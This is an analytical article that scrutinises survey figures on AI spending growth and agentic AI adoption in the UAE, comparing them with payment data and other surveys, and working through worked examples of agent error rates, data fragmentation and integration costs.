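This would mean that IT departments also spend much more on everything else. If the budget is $100 now, $15.80 goes to AI and $84.20 to laptops, networks, ordinary software and the rest. A year later the budget would be $143, with $28.60 for AI and $114.40 for everything else, a rise of 36%. KPMG found that organisations in the UAE spend about a third of their technology budgets on keeping existing systems stable, and it is hard to see why that work would suddenly need a third more money.

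The Singapore figures have the same problem. AI's share of IT budgets there is 15.4%, and organisations expect AI spending to rise by 83% and its share to reach about 20%. For both to happen, IT budgets would have to grow by 41%. The mismatch is therefore unlikely to be a typing error in one release.

The simplest explanation is that 81% is an average of growth rates. For example, two firms might have equal, unchanging IT budgets. One spends 30% of its budget on AI and raises that spending by 20%, and the other spends 1.6% and raises it by 142%. Their shares become 36% and 3.9%. The average growth rate is 81%, and the average share rises from 15.8% to 19.9%. Both averages match ServiceNow's figures, even though neither IT budget grows and the firms' combined AI spending rises by only 26%.

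Real organisations are more varied than this pair, and their IT budgets are probably growing a little. But the example shows that the published figures can look inconsistent even if everyone answered carefully. If this explanation is right, the expected growth in total AI spending is much closer to 27% than to 81%, since 27% growth would raise AI's share from 15.8% to 20% if budgets stayed flat. The 110% global rise and the UAE's 105% presumably come from the same kind of calculation, so total spending may have risen by far less than 100% in those cases too.

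AI spending outside the IT budget could also explain part of the mismatch. Gartner (2026) found that the marketing chiefs it surveyed allocated an average of 15.3% of their marketing budgets to AI. If ServiceNow's growth figure includes this money but its share covers only IT budgets, total AI spending can grow faster than the share implies. However, spending outside IT would have to grow much faster than spending within it. If half of AI spending is outside IT and the IT half grows by 27%, the other half must grow by 135% for the total to grow by 81%.

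Timing is a weaker explanation. If "next year" means 2026, IT budgets have an extra year to grow before 2027, and 43% over two years is about 20% a year. But this would require AI spending to stay flat in the second year, which hardly anyone expects.

Another possibility is that the executives' answers are inconsistent. An executive may expect AI spending to "nearly double" and AI to take "about a fifth" of the budget without checking one figure against the other, and 20% is a suspiciously round number.

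The 15.8% share is higher than two other surveys found. Creative Strategies put AI at roughly 9% of IT spending, and Gartner found that functional leaders had allocated an average of 12% of their budgets to AI in 2025. The three surveys asked different people about different budgets, so they don't strictly contradict one another. An executive who counts a whole software package as AI because it has an AI feature will also report a higher share than one who counts only the feature, and that might produce a gap about as large as the one between 9% and 15.8%.

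The same check is not possible for the UAE, because the announcement gave the 105% rise and an expected share of "almost one fifth" by 2027, as MEA Tech Watch reported, but not the current share or the expected growth for next year.

### What executives had expected

In the 2025 edition, Kotu and colleagues reported that executives expected a much smaller rise for the following fiscal year, about 8.6% on average.

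An organisation that spent $100 on AI and planned an 8.6% rise would have budgeted $108.60. If its spending rose by 110%, it spent $210, which is 93% over its plan. Companies do overspend on new technology, but finance departments are meant to prevent overspending on this scale.

The 110% rise and the earlier forecast of 8.6% may not cover the same year. If the 110% compares 2025 with 2024, the forecast for the "next fiscal year" is better compared with the 81% rise that executives now expect. Even then, the planned increase would have gone from 8.6% to 81%.

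Part of the change could be real. AI agents spread quickly in that period, and a company that had planned only to renew a few chatbot licences may have ended up paying for a large new project. The new research firm may also have asked a different question or surveyed different people. Kotu and colleagues described their 8.6% as an average, so the gap would not be fully explained by reading it as a forecast of growth in total spending and the 110% as an average of growth rates.

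Other surveys from the period disagree about how fast budgets grew. The consultancy BCG (2026) reported that companies planned to double their AI spending in 2026, which is close to ServiceNow's result. It also found that 94% of chief executives would keep investing at current or higher levels even if AI did not pay off within the next year. Gartner reported that 85% of functional leaders planned to increase AI spending in 2026, which supports growth but does not show how fast.

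Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2025*, which questioned 352 senior executives in IT and AI departments, instead found "a dramatic slowdown in AI budget increases" from the year before. Its *Global Corporate Survey 2026*, which questioned 306 executives, found budget growth picking up again for 2027 after a more cautious year. Budgets can still grow, perhaps even quickly, when increases slow down, but a year in which AI budgets more than doubled would be hard to call cautious.

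BCG's result makes it likely that many large companies planned big increases, but it cannot show that they spent the money. The earlier forecast of 8.6% was wrong, which is a good reason not to rely much on the new forecast of 81%.

### Doubling in every country

ITPro's *UK firms still can't master the basics* reports a 102% rise in the UK, a seventh country alongside the six already mentioned, so the UAE's 105% rise was not the smallest.

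| | Rise in AI spending | AI's share of IT budgets now | Share expected by 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 124% | – | – |
| India | 119% | 16.6% | 21.3% |
| Germany | 118% | – | about 20% |
| Australia | 115% | – | – |
| EMEA | 113% | – | just over 20% |
| Global | 110% | 15.8% | about 20% |
| Singapore | 108% | 15.4% | about 20% |
| UAE | 105% | – | almost 20% |
| UK | 102% | – | – |

These are very different economies. India has a huge software industry and low wages, Germany has many old manufacturers and a weak economy, and the UAE has a government that has promoted AI for more than a decade. Yet AI spending slightly more than doubled in all of them. The expected share for 2027 was also around a fifth wherever ServiceNow published one.

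Some similarity between countries is to be expected, because companies everywhere buy AI from many of the same suppliers, and a new product usually goes on sale in Mumbai, Munich and Dubai within weeks. Multinational companies may also set one AI budget for offices in several countries. If causes like these explain the doubling, the 105% rise is mostly evidence about the worldwide AI market rather than the UAE.

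The differences between countries may be due to chance. If organisations' growth rates had a standard deviation of about 94 percentage points, which is modest for growth rates that average 110%, random sampling alone would produce about as much variation as there is between the six countries with known sample sizes. The UAE's margin of error would then be about 18 points either way, a range that would include every other country in the table except Saudi Arabia. The gap with Saudi Arabia would still be within the margin of error for comparing two small samples. The figures are therefore weak support for headlines about which country's AI spending is growing fastest.

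The similarity between the national averages also makes it unlikely that a few extreme answers produced the doubling. In the example with five organisations at 1,150%, the standard deviation would be about 240 points, and national averages based on samples of this size would typically differ by much more than they do. So a good many organisations probably reported large increases. But the questionnaire could also have made the averages similar. If it offered a fixed set of answers, with "more than doubled" at the top, extreme growth rates would be recorded under that answer, pulling every country's average towards the same value.

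The amount of money behind a percentage rise also depends on the starting point. Suppose UAE organisations spent an average of $1m on AI last year and Saudi ones $500,000. A 105% rise would add $1.05m in the UAE, while a 124% rise would add only $620,000 in Saudi Arabia. If the UAE had a head start in AI, we would expect its spending to grow at a slightly lower rate.

The 105% rise is weak support for ServiceNow's view that money is not the problem, because it doesn't show how much organisations spend. An organisation that raises its AI spending by 105%, from $20,000 to $41,000, may still have too little to connect two old databases. AI's expected share of IT budgets, nearly a fifth, is better evidence because it compares AI with other spending, but it is a forecast, and the amount it represents depends on the size of those budgets.

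### What businesses in the UAE pay

Payment records avoid some of these problems because they show what companies paid rather than what an executive remembers or expects. IT Business Net's *The UAE's AI Adoption Is a World Record* (November 2026) reported on an index from Pemo, a Dubai company whose platform manages business spending. Among UAE businesses that paid for AI tools in the third quarter of 2026, the typical monthly bill was AED 268, or about $73.

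Pemo based the index on roughly 3.5 million anonymised transactions from October 2025 to September 2026. It found that 29% of businesses had paid for at least one AI tool, and two-thirds of those used only one. Among technology firms, 50% had paid for AI, with a typical bill of AED 880 a month. The share was 46% among marketing agencies, 17% in construction and 16% in hospitality.

AI spending in Pemo's data was about five times as high as a year before, a rise of around 400%. An earlier Pemo analysis, covered in MENA Startup Digest's *Pemo Report*, found a 521% rise from January 2025 to February 2026. That analysis used card and bill payments from more than 6,000 businesses, and small and medium-sized enterprises accounted for 59% of the AI spending.

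The payment data confirm that AI spending in the UAE grew quickly, and even make ServiceNow's 105% look low. But a growth rate can mean little when spending starts near zero. A firm that went from one $15 subscription to five would match Pemo's fivefold rise and still pay only $75 a month. Much of the growth may come from firms that had paid nothing before. Pemo found that 12% of businesses were actively paying for AI tools in early 2026, compared with 29% in the third quarter, although the two reports may not have counted payers in the same way.

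Pemo's figures have gaps too. They cover only its own customers, who chose a modern payments platform and may be readier than most firms to try new software. If Pemo gained customers during the year and did not correct for it, the total would have grown even if no firm had spent more. The index also leaves out AI bundled with Microsoft and Google office software, and large companies may not use Pemo cards to pay for their contracts with software suppliers.

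Alaan's *AI spend increased by 83% across UAE businesses* gives similar results from another company's cards. Among more than 1,200 UAE businesses, AI spending rose by 83% in six months, while total software spending rose by 11%. The page seems to date from autumn 2024, so AI spending was probably already growing rapidly from a small base well before the year that ServiceNow measured.

Neither company's data can confirm or refute ServiceNow's figure, because the data mostly cover a different kind of business. Sameh (2026), chief marketing officer at Fortis, writes in *Trust in AI* that SMEs make up 94% of businesses in the UAE and complains that most discussion of AI in the country ignores them. ServiceNow's announcement doesn't give the sizes of the "organisations" in its UAE sample, but when the company urges organisations to put their agents under a single control tower, it can hardly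 mean firms that pay $73 a month for one AI tool.

KPMG's survey gives a better idea of the larger budgets. KPMG questioned 2,500 technology leaders worldwide, 70 of them in the UAE, in industries including government, finance, energy and healthcare. Half of the UAE respondents said their organisation typically invested between $50m and $99.9m a year in digital technologies.

If an organisation at the bottom of that range spent 15.8% of the money on AI, that would be $7.9m a year. The typical business in Pemo's index spends about $876, so it would take about 9,000 of them to match that one organisation. Growth in the UAE's total AI spending therefore depends mainly on a fairly small number of big organisations. The 15.8% is ServiceNow's global figure, and "digital technologies" may cover more or less than an IT budget, but the difference in scale is too large for this to matter.

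KPMG also described digital investment of $50m to $99.9m in the UAE as greatly exceeding global benchmarks. That is true of the range itself, where the UAE has 50% of respondents and the world 28%. Above it the order is reversed:

| Typical yearly investment in digital technologies | UAE | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50m | 17% | 25% |
| $50m–99.9m | 50% | 28% |
| $100m–249.9m | 23% | 26% |
| $250m–499.9m | 7% | 16% |
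| $500m or more | 2% | 5% |

In the UAE, 32% of organisations invested $100m or more, compared with 47% worldwide. If each organisation invested the midpoint of its range, and those in the top range invested $500m, the average would be about $118m in the UAE and $158m worldwide. UAE organisations in this survey therefore seem to invest less on average than their global peers, perhaps because they are smaller.

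In KPMG's survey, 80% of UAE respondents chose AI and automation as a priority for the next twelve months, slightly more than the 76% worldwide. Cybersecurity came first at 87%, and modern methods of developing software were just ahead of AI at 81%. KPMG did not publish a figure for AI spending or its growth, but AI is one of several competing priorities for these organisations, which fits AI taking a fifth of IT budgets better than AI spending doubling every year.

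Most of the money probably goes to outside suppliers. If a technology disrupted their business, 95% of KPMG's UAE respondents said they would buy what they needed or combine buying with their own development. Only 4% would invest in internal research and development, compared with 19% worldwide. A rise in suppliers' prices would therefore increase AI spending, even if the organisations got nothing more for it.

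### Data centres

The 105% rise almost certainly excludes the largest AI investments in the UAE, such as the planned data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi and spending by foreign technology companies. The National mentioned these in the same article as ServiceNow's results, but ThoughtLab asked executives about their own organisations, and a bank or a hospital group does not report what an American technology company spends on a building in Abu Dhabi.

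The two kinds of spending can also move independently. A data centre in the UAE can sell its computing power to customers in other countries, so construction could grow quickly even if local companies barely used AI. A company in Dubai can double its AI spending by renting software that runs in Ireland, which requires no construction in the UAE.

Government spending is harder to separate. Sameh noted that the UAE plans to use agentic AI in half of federal services and operations within two years. If some of ThoughtLab's 100 executives came from public bodies, the 105% rise could include spending on that plan, but public money for a data centre would probably come from a different budget.

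Adding business spending on AI to data-centre investment would count some of the money twice. A developer might spend $1bn on a data centre in Abu Dhabi and then recover the cost by renting out its computers. If a local airline rents some of them, its fees count as AI spending, but they also help repay the $1bn already counted as investment.

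## How far UAE organisations have got with AI

Of the 100 UAE executives, 57 said their organisations had implemented agentic AI, and seven said theirs had used it to create autonomous workflows. If those seven are among the 57, about 12% of the UAE organisations with agents had created such workflows, compared with about 15% worldwide. The other 50 had agents that did simpler tasks, such as drafting a reply or filling in a form.

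### From assistant to autonomous workflow

An organisation can hand work over to AI gradually. Suppose a hotel in Dubai receives an invoice for AED 18,000 from its window-cleaning company.

At the simplest level, a clerk in the accounts office uses a personal assistant, such as a chatbot. The clerk pastes in the invoice, asks whether anything looks odd and gets help with an email about a missing order number. The chatbot does nothing until the clerk asks and has no access to the hotel's systems. The hotel's managers may not know that the clerk uses it.

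A single-task agent starts work by itself. An invoice agent, for example, opens each invoice that arrives, finds the supplier's name, the amount and the tax number, and enters them in the finance system. The clerk checks the entry and does everything else.

A process within one department combines several such tasks. In finance, for example, software reads the invoice, finds the matching purchase order, checks the tax, looks for duplicates, charges the cost to the right budget and schedules the payment. The clerk sees only the invoices that don't match. All of this happens under one manager, and mostly in one system.

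A process that spans several departments is much harder to set up. Before paying a window-cleaning bill for AED 18,000, for example, the software has to check the housekeeping records to see whether the cleaners came, and the purchasing department's contract to see whether the price is right. If the cleaners missed a week, it requests a credit, adjusts the housekeeping budget and pays the smaller amount. The software needs permission to read and change records in several systems, and several managers have to accept decisions by software that none of them controls alone.

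ServiceNow's 57% could include any organisation with an agent, even one that does a single task. The 7% probably includes organisations that use agents for processes within one department, since these already have several steps, though some executives may have counted only processes that cross departments. In Struble's terms, most UAE organisations with agents have automation, which speeds up individual tasks, rather than orchestration.

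### How errors add up

Processing the hotel's invoice takes about ten steps, and one mistake is often enough to spoil the result. A person or software has to read the invoice, identify the supplier, find the order, confirm the work, compare the price, check the tax, rule out a duplicate, choose the budget, confirm that the amount is within the approval limit, and pay.

Suppose each step is right with probability p, and errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one step makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all n steps are right is then pⁿ:

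| Accuracy of each step | 4 steps all right | 10 steps all right | 20 steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% | 98% |

An agent that is 95% accurate can be very useful for a single task, because a clerk only has to correct one entry in twenty. But if processing an invoice takes ten steps at that accuracy, only 60% of invoices would be right, and a hotel with 1,000 invoices a month would have about 400 wrong ones. At 99% accuracy per step, about 100 would still be wrong. An organisation with ten good single-task agents therefore can't join them together and leave them unsupervised.

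In practice, errors are rarely independent. A blurred scan can cause several mistakes on the same invoice. At one extreme, the agent gets all ten steps wrong on one unusual invoice in twenty and handles the others perfectly. Each step is then 95% accurate, and 95% of invoices come out right. At the other extreme, no invoice has more than one error, so each step fails on a different 5% of invoices and only half come out right. The same accuracy per step can therefore give anything from 50% to 95% overall.

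Checks also change the result. Suppose an automatic check after each step catches 90% of errors and, for simplicity, never raises a false alarm. If a clerk fixes every error the check catches, 95% of invoices end up right instead of 60%. But the clerk has to deal with about 37% of all invoices, which is a lot for a process meant to run by itself.

The agent could instead try again whenever the check catches an error, and call the clerk only if it fails twice. If the second attempt is as accurate as the first, the chance that a step goes right without the clerk is

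p + (1 − p) × c × p

where c is the share of errors that the check catches. With p at 0.95 and c at 0.9, this comes to 0.993, so the agent gets all ten steps right on about 93% of invoices. The clerk now sees only 2% of them, yet the share that ends up right is still about 95%. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy comes from the check, while the retry mostly saves the clerk's time.

The remaining 5%, about 50 invoices a month, look correct but contain errors that the check missed. More retries would not help, because the agent gets no signal that these invoices are wrong. With the same agent, a better check that caught 99% of errors would bring the share of correct invoices to about 99.5%.

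Retries also work less well if the agent tends to repeat its mistakes, which is likely when the invoice is confusing. If the second attempt succeeded only half the time, the clerk would handle almost a fifth of invoices rather than 2%.

### What agents can do

Software development is a good example of work that suits agents. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), AI agents were associated with 83,000 pull requests, or proposed code changes, on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, about 28 times as many. Programmers can run automatic tests on a change before they accept it, and can usually undo it if it causes trouble. A hotel paying its window cleaners has no automatic test for whether they came, and can't reverse the payment as easily.

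Microsoft also quotes test results for GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. The model completed about 77% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, where an agent types commands into a computer, and about 65% in OSWorld, where it uses ordinary desktop programs. If a task took ten independent steps, a 65% completion rate would mean about 96% accuracy per step. Stronger models have come out since, so an organisation that judged agents too unreliable early in the year would need to test them again.

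TradeArabia's *AI agents move towards taking action says study* (2026) reported in November that some companies already let agents issue refunds, update records and move money. This shows that businesses are willing to use agents for consequential work, but not that the agents do it well. The research is linked to Cequence, a security company with a commercial interest in drawing attention to the risks.

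### Two readings of the 7%

ServiceNow treats the low share of autonomous workflows as a failure to follow through. Its best evidence is that 36% of Pacesetters worldwide use agentic AI to create autonomous workflows, compared with 2% of other organisations, according to Struble. If a third of the leaders can do it, the technology can't be the only obstacle.

However, part of that difference comes from how the maturity score is calculated. AI-enabled workflows are one of its seven pillars, so building them improves an organisation's chance of becoming a Pacesetter. Even among Pacesetters, almost two-thirds had not built any. The comparison shows that organisations can build autonomous workflows, but not that every organisation without them has fallen short.

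Alternatively, firms may sensibly be keeping people in charge of steps where a mistake would have serious consequences. People Matters' *UAE firms increase AI spending, but execution gaps continue* describes the UAE's approach to agentic AI as "cautious", with organisations still building the governance, trust and operational foundations for autonomous AI.

Whether caution saves money depends on the cost of errors. Suppose reviewing an invoice costs the hotel AED 15 in staff time, and a wrong payment costs it AED 600 on average, after it has recovered what it can. If reviewers catch every error, reviewing every invoice saves money if more than one in 40 is wrong. With 5% wrong, as in the example with checks and retries, reviewing 1,000 invoices costs AED 15,000 and prevents losses of AED 30,000. If only 1% were wrong, the same reviews would prevent AED 6,000 of losses, and the hotel would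 do better to review only the largest invoices.

Caution is therefore a good reason to have a manager approve large payments, but it doesn't explain well why so few organisations let AI run processes in which mistakes do little harm, such as resetting a password or booking a meeting room. One such process might have been enough for an executive to report an autonomous workflow. Struble also writes that "autonomous doesn't mean unattended", so an organisation can keep a person involved in the important steps and still call the workflow autonomous.

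Lack of time may explain better than failure or caution why 50 UAE organisations had agents but no autonomous workflows. In 2025 only a third of organisations worldwide had reached the pilot stage with agentic AI, and ThoughtLab had finished collecting its answers by early May 2026, so many of the 50 had probably owned their first agent for less than a year. Connecting the data and agreeing who may approve what takes much longer than buying an agent.

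The most likely explanation is that most of these organisations had not finished and some were holding back on purpose. ServiceNow could test this by asking organisations without autonomous workflows whether they had tried and given up, decided against them, or not yet started, since each group would need different advice.

### People who use AI and organisations that depend on it

The UAE looks far more advanced in Microsoft's ranking than its ServiceNow score of 48 suggests. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported that 73.3% of people in the UAE aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product, which produces text, images or other content, in the second quarter of 2026. Singapore was second at 64.3%, and the world average was 18.8%. The UAE's lead over Singapore grew from 3.1 percentage points in the second half of 2025 to 6.7 in the first quarter of 2026 and 9.0 in the second.

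Microsoft estimates these shares from how people use their computers rather than from a questionnaire, which avoids executives flattering their own organisations. It analyses anonymised data from more than a billion Windows devices, then adjusts for devices it can't see and for differences in internet access and population, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). But the adjustment is an estimate, and it matters most where people mainly use AI on their phones.

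The measure also counts someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a quarter the same as someone who works with agents all day. It doesn't show whether employers have changed anything. The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, ranked only 21st in the first quarter, at 31.3%. Saudi Arabia rose to 25th in the second quarter, far behind the UAE, although it scored two points higher than the UAE on ServiceNow's index.

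MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) reports that the ranking covers 147 economies. In October, Combs reported on a comparison of eight countries in *UAE among global leaders in AI agent adoption, analysis shows* (2026). This comparison is closer to ServiceNow's subject because it concerned agents, but a place among the leaders of eight countries is a weaker result than first place among 147. Combs also described it as a study of technology acceptance. Accepting agents can mean being willing to use them, already using them or running a business process with them, and a country could lead in willingness while running few business processes with agents.

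Other studies of the UAE counted workers or companies. Abigael (2026), in *AI used by 85 per cent of UAE workers*, covered a study of more than 5,000 residents. Al-Ittihad (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported on companies' use of AI as measured by the UAE government's AI office and Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing. Middle East AI News' *UAE organisations lead world on AI agent adoption, study finds* covered a question about agents in KPMG's technology survey. The results vary widely:

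| Who or what the researchers counted | UAE result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 15–64 who used generative AI in the quarter | 73.3% | RYT9 |
| Workers who use AI | 85% | Abigael |
| Companies that have adopted AI | 72% | Al-Ittihad |
| Organisations that embed AI agents in workflows, products and services | 97% | Middle East AI News |
| Organisations that have implemented agentic AI | 57% | People Matters |
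| Organisations that have created autonomous workflows with it | 7% | People Matters |

The 97% and the 57% are the hardest to reconcile, because both are meant to measure how many organisations use agents. The 40-point difference is too large to be chance, even with only 70 UAE respondents in KPMG's survey and 100 in ServiceNow's. KPMG's sample included many organisations with large technology budgets, and an executive could agree that the organisation is "embedding" agents when it has one in a single product. Middle East AI News concluded that agentic AI seemed to have moved from pilots to "core operational reality" in the UAE. The 7% makes this hard to believe, unless core operations can include agents whose work a person has to approve, such as drafting emails.

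The accountancy and consulting firm Deloitte (2026) instead asked more than 3,200 business and IT leaders in 24 countries how extensively their organisations used agentic AI. It reported in its Middle East release that 23% of organisations used it to at least a moderate extent, and nearly three in four expected to use agents at scale within two years. The 23% figure is between ServiceNow's 57% and 7%, which makes sense if many organisations have an agent somewhere but few rely on one.

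Deloitte's other figures also suggest that AI has spread faster than work has changed. The share of workers with access to approved AI tools rose from under 40% to almost 60% in a year, but 84% of organisations had not redesigned jobs or workflows around AI. Among Middle East respondents, 34% were using AI to deeply transform their products, processes or business models, and 37% were using it to improve productivity with little change to how they operated.

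These results are weak evidence about the UAE. Deloitte's release doesn't say how many respondents were in the Middle East or report UAE results separately. It attributes some figures to Middle East respondents and others only to "organizations", so the 23% and the 84% may describe the worldwide sample.

A country can lead the world in personal use of AI while its organisations have only middling AI maturity, because personal use takes less preparation. Someone with a phone can start using a chatbot in a minute, often for free and without asking anyone. An organisation that wants an autonomous workflow has to connect its systems, agree permissions and have a manager who will take responsibility for mistakes.

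Employees may also have less reason to welcome an autonomous workflow than an AI assistant. Abigael reported that UAE workers worry AI will take their jobs. A clerk who uses a chatbot to write faster keeps the job and saves some time. To automate the whole process, the company needs the clerk to explain the exceptions and unwritten rules, and the clerk may reasonably wonder whether the job will still exist afterwards.

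### Agents in companies and public services

Dubai Chambers, the emirate's main business body, is trying to speed up the use of AI agents in private firms. *Dubai accelerates India deal to adopt agentic AI in private sector* (Cabral, 2026) reported in August that the organisation had an agreement with India to bring the technology into mainstream business, which should also help Indian technology companies expand in the Emirates. The agreement fits ServiceNow's results, since Dubai Chambers would have little need to bring agents into the mainstream if most firms already depended on them.

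UAE institutions are also using AI for work like that in the invoice example. In the newspaper Emarat Al Youm, Al-Sherbiny (2026) quoted officials and experts who expected AI to speed up transactions and improve supply operations. Readers could learn more from a deployment if its owner published how many transactions the AI completed without help, how long transactions took before and after AI was introduced, and how many went wrong.

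The federal government has the most ambitious plan. According to Sameh, it intends to use agentic AI in half of federal services and operations within two years. How hard this will be depends on what counts as use. When someone applies for a business licence, an agent might only read the attached documents and fill in a form for an official, or it might check the applicant's records at several ministries, decide the case and issue the licence. If reading documents and filling in forms is enough, the government could reach its target without creating any autonomous workflows.

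The government also plans to monitor its AI agents. Sky News Arabia (2026) reported in October that the UAE had revealed an "agents control tower" to track the decisions of AI systems. Omar Sultan Al Olama, the minister for AI, described an approach that expands the use of agents while keeping high standards of governance, responsibility and protection for people.

Such supervision works best if it catches mistakes before they affect anyone. A service that handled a million applications a year with 99% accuracy would still get 10,000 wrong. If an agent refuses a licence by mistake, officials can grant it later, but the applicant may already have lost a month's trade. The government has a good reason to keep an official at the final step of such decisions, even if an executive answering ServiceNow's questionnaire would then hesitate to call the workflow autonomous.

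## How disconnected data slows the use of AI

An AI agent good at single tasks can still fail at a whole process because a record it needs is wrong, outdated or inaccessible. According to Arabian Reseller, 77% of the UAE executives named "inadequate data accuracy, access and management" as a major barrier to AI. It was the most common barrier worldwide in ServiceNow's survey.

That answer combines three problems. Data is accurate if it matches the facts, so a payroll record with an old bank account number is inaccurate even if every program in the company can read it. Access means that a person or program can get the data, which requires both a technical connection and permission. Management means deciding which copy is official, who may change it, how changes reach the other copies and when to delete the data.

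The 77% figure doesn't show which of the three problems is most common. If each of these executives had only one problem, each problem might affect about a quarter of organisations. Or they might all have all three. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because connecting two systems won't correct a wrong bank account number.

A year earlier, UAE organisations named data security as the top barrier, according to MEA Tech Watch's *ServiceNow Index*. The result may have changed because the new research firm offered a different list of answers. But the spread of agents could also have changed what executives worry about. The main danger with a chatbot is that a clerk pastes in something confidential, whereas an agent also has to find the right record and act on it.

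### A new employee's first day

Suppose the hotel in Dubai hires an accountant, Mohammed Hussain, who starts on a Monday. An agent has to set up his account, put him on the payroll and assign him a laptop. The hotel keeps the details in four systems, and each identifies him differently:

| System | What it holds | How it identifies an employee |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | Contract, job grade, workplace | Passport number |
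| Identity | Login and access rights | Email address |
| Payroll | Salary and bank account | Employee number |
| Equipment | Laptops and who has them | Name |

The first obstacle is matching the laptop to the accountant. The manager ordered it for "Mohamed Hussein", another common English spelling of the accountant's Arabic name, but a cook named Mohamed Hussein already works in the kitchen. If the agent accepts only exact matches, it misses the order and orders a second laptop. If it accepts similar spellings, it may assign the laptop to the cook. An Emirates ID number would identify the right person, but the equipment system doesn't hold one, and a recruit from abroad may not have one on the first day.

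Next, the agent needs the accountant's job grade to decide which financial files he may open. The grade is on the same page of the personnel system as his salary and medical details, so the personnel manager has sensibly not let the agent read that page. Connecting the two systems would not remove this restriction. The hotel would have to let the agent see only the grade, if its software allows that.

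Old copies of data also cause errors. The identity system copies the personnel records every midnight, so if the hotel moves the accountant to its sister hotel at nine on Monday morning, the identity system has the old workplace until midnight. If the equipment system takes its own midnight copy from the identity system, it can be a further day behind. An agent that reads one of these copies gives the accountant access to the wrong hotel's accounts, and it doesn't ask for help because nothing looks wrong.

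Finally, the payroll program dates from the 1990s and has no interface for other software to enter data. The agent therefore prepares the bank details, and a clerk types them in.

By lunchtime the agent has created an account and filled in most of the forms, with help from three people. An executive could truthfully report that the hotel uses agentic AI but has no autonomous workflow. A more capable AI model might infer that a cook probably doesn't need a laptop with accounting software, but it still couldn't read a page it has no permission to open or find the transfer in a copy of the data made the night before.

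### How many connections a company needs

If n systems all exchange data directly with each other, each has n − 1 connections. Multiplying by n counts every connection twice, so the total is n(n − 1)/2. If each system connects only to a shared layer instead, the total is n.

| Systems | Direct connections, at most | Connections to a shared layer | Share of pairs at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
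| 4 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 10 | 45 | 10 | 22% |
| 20 | 190 | 20 | 11% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 50 | 4% |

Connecting an eleventh system directly to the ten others could take ten new connections, while connecting it to a shared layer would take only one. Organisations often have many systems. The Salvation Army's chief information officer in Australia told ServiceNow that staff had to navigate more than 20 applications to do their jobs.

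Ten systems need all 45 connections only if every pair has to exchange data, and many pairs never do. The hotel's payroll system, for example, doesn't use the restaurant's table bookings. The last column of the table accounts for this. With ten systems, a shared layer saves connections only if more than 22% of the possible pairs need to exchange data.

The layer also costs money. Suppose each connection costs AED 50,000 and the layer costs AED 1m. Connecting ten systems through the layer would cost AED 1.5m, as much as 30 direct connections. A hotel that needs only 12 direct connections between its ten systems would pay AED 600,000 for them, so it has no reason to buy the layer yet. If it needed 40, the layer would save it AED 500,000.

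A shared layer doesn't make the data in different systems consistent, either. If the personnel system lists the day a contract begins as the start date and the payroll system lists the first day of paid work, someone has to decide which date the agent should use. A shared layer can also spread mistakes faster. Ramzipoor quotes Vijay Kotu, ServiceNow's chief analytics officer, who warns that connected agents amplify each other's errors as well as each other's value.

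### Remedies and their costs

The hotel could replace its four systems with one. The accountant would then have a single record, so the agent would have nothing to match. Modern business software also usually has an interface for other programs. But this is the slowest and most disruptive remedy. Staff have to learn the new system, and someone has to clean up the old records, because a wrong bank account number is still wrong after the move. A company also can't suspend its payroll for a month, so it may have to run and pay for both systems until they give the same results.

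Some replacements are less extensive. Short describes how Hitachi Energy replaced four service systems with one portal, where more than 50,000 employees make IT, personnel and finance requests. Requests to its service desk fell by 25% in the first week, and automation and self-service saved 83,000 hours. The time saved is less than two hours per employee, and one week is too short to show that the fall in requests lasted. Such a portal can also leave separate payroll and personnel systems in place.

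A shared data platform leaves the old systems running and copies their data into one place, where software matches the records and keeps one agreed version of each. This can be a big project. ITPro reported that HMRC, the UK's tax authority, had signed a £175m deal with the software company Quantexa to improve its core data infrastructure. A hotel would pay far less but face the same limits. The copies may be hours old, and an agent that can read the accountant's salary on the platform still needs a way to change it in the payroll system.

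Connectors are small programs that pass data between systems through their interfaces. They are often the cheapest choice, particularly when a supplier has already built one for a popular pair of products. However, an update to either product can break a connector, and a connector cannot work with a payroll program that has no interface. Connectors also pass on any errors in the data.

The Salvation Army's assistant, Goldie, shows how much an organisation can do with AI without replacing all its systems. ServiceNow reported that Goldie resolved 90% of queries without passing them to a person. ServiceNow presents this as the opposite of adding AI to fragmented systems, but the charity's chief information officer describes a "single, conversational front door" for a workforce with more than 20 applications. Answering a question is also easier than changing records in several systems.

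If old software has no interface for other programs, an agent can use it as a person would, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. The hotel could start using such an agent for payroll within days, without changing the payroll program. However, a moved button or an unexpected message can confuse the agent, and if it logs in with a clerk's account, it gets all of the clerk's access. Even with the newest models, payroll entries need a check that the right number reached the right record. Working through the screen also doesn't resolve mismatches between two systems.

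It may be cheaper to remove steps first. The bank Standard Chartered redesigned its onboarding of new colleagues, which is close to the hotel's case. According to ServiceNow, the bank mapped every step, decided which ones needed human judgement, and changed roles and workflows to fit. It expects hiring managers to spend 35% less effort on each new colleague and its personnel teams to become about 20% more productive. These are forecasts, but the order of work makes sense. If the hotel stopped keeping a separate list of laptops by name, it would have one fewer system to connect and would not need to match different spellings of names.

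These remedies all take time, which fits executives' modest expectations. According to Ramzipoor, only 20% of executives worldwide expect to have autonomous workflows in two years, compared with 9% today.

### Testing the claim with country figures

If old systems hold AI back, countries where more organisations have replaced them should tend to have more autonomous workflows. Six countries have published figures for both:

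| Country | Executives surveyed | Have replaced legacy systems | Have autonomous workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 200 | 23% | 10% |
| India | 350 | 18% | 11% |
| UK | 250 | 17% | 6% |
| Germany | 250 | 15% | 11% |
| UAE | 100 | 14% | 7% |
| Saudi Arabia | 100 | 13% | 10% |

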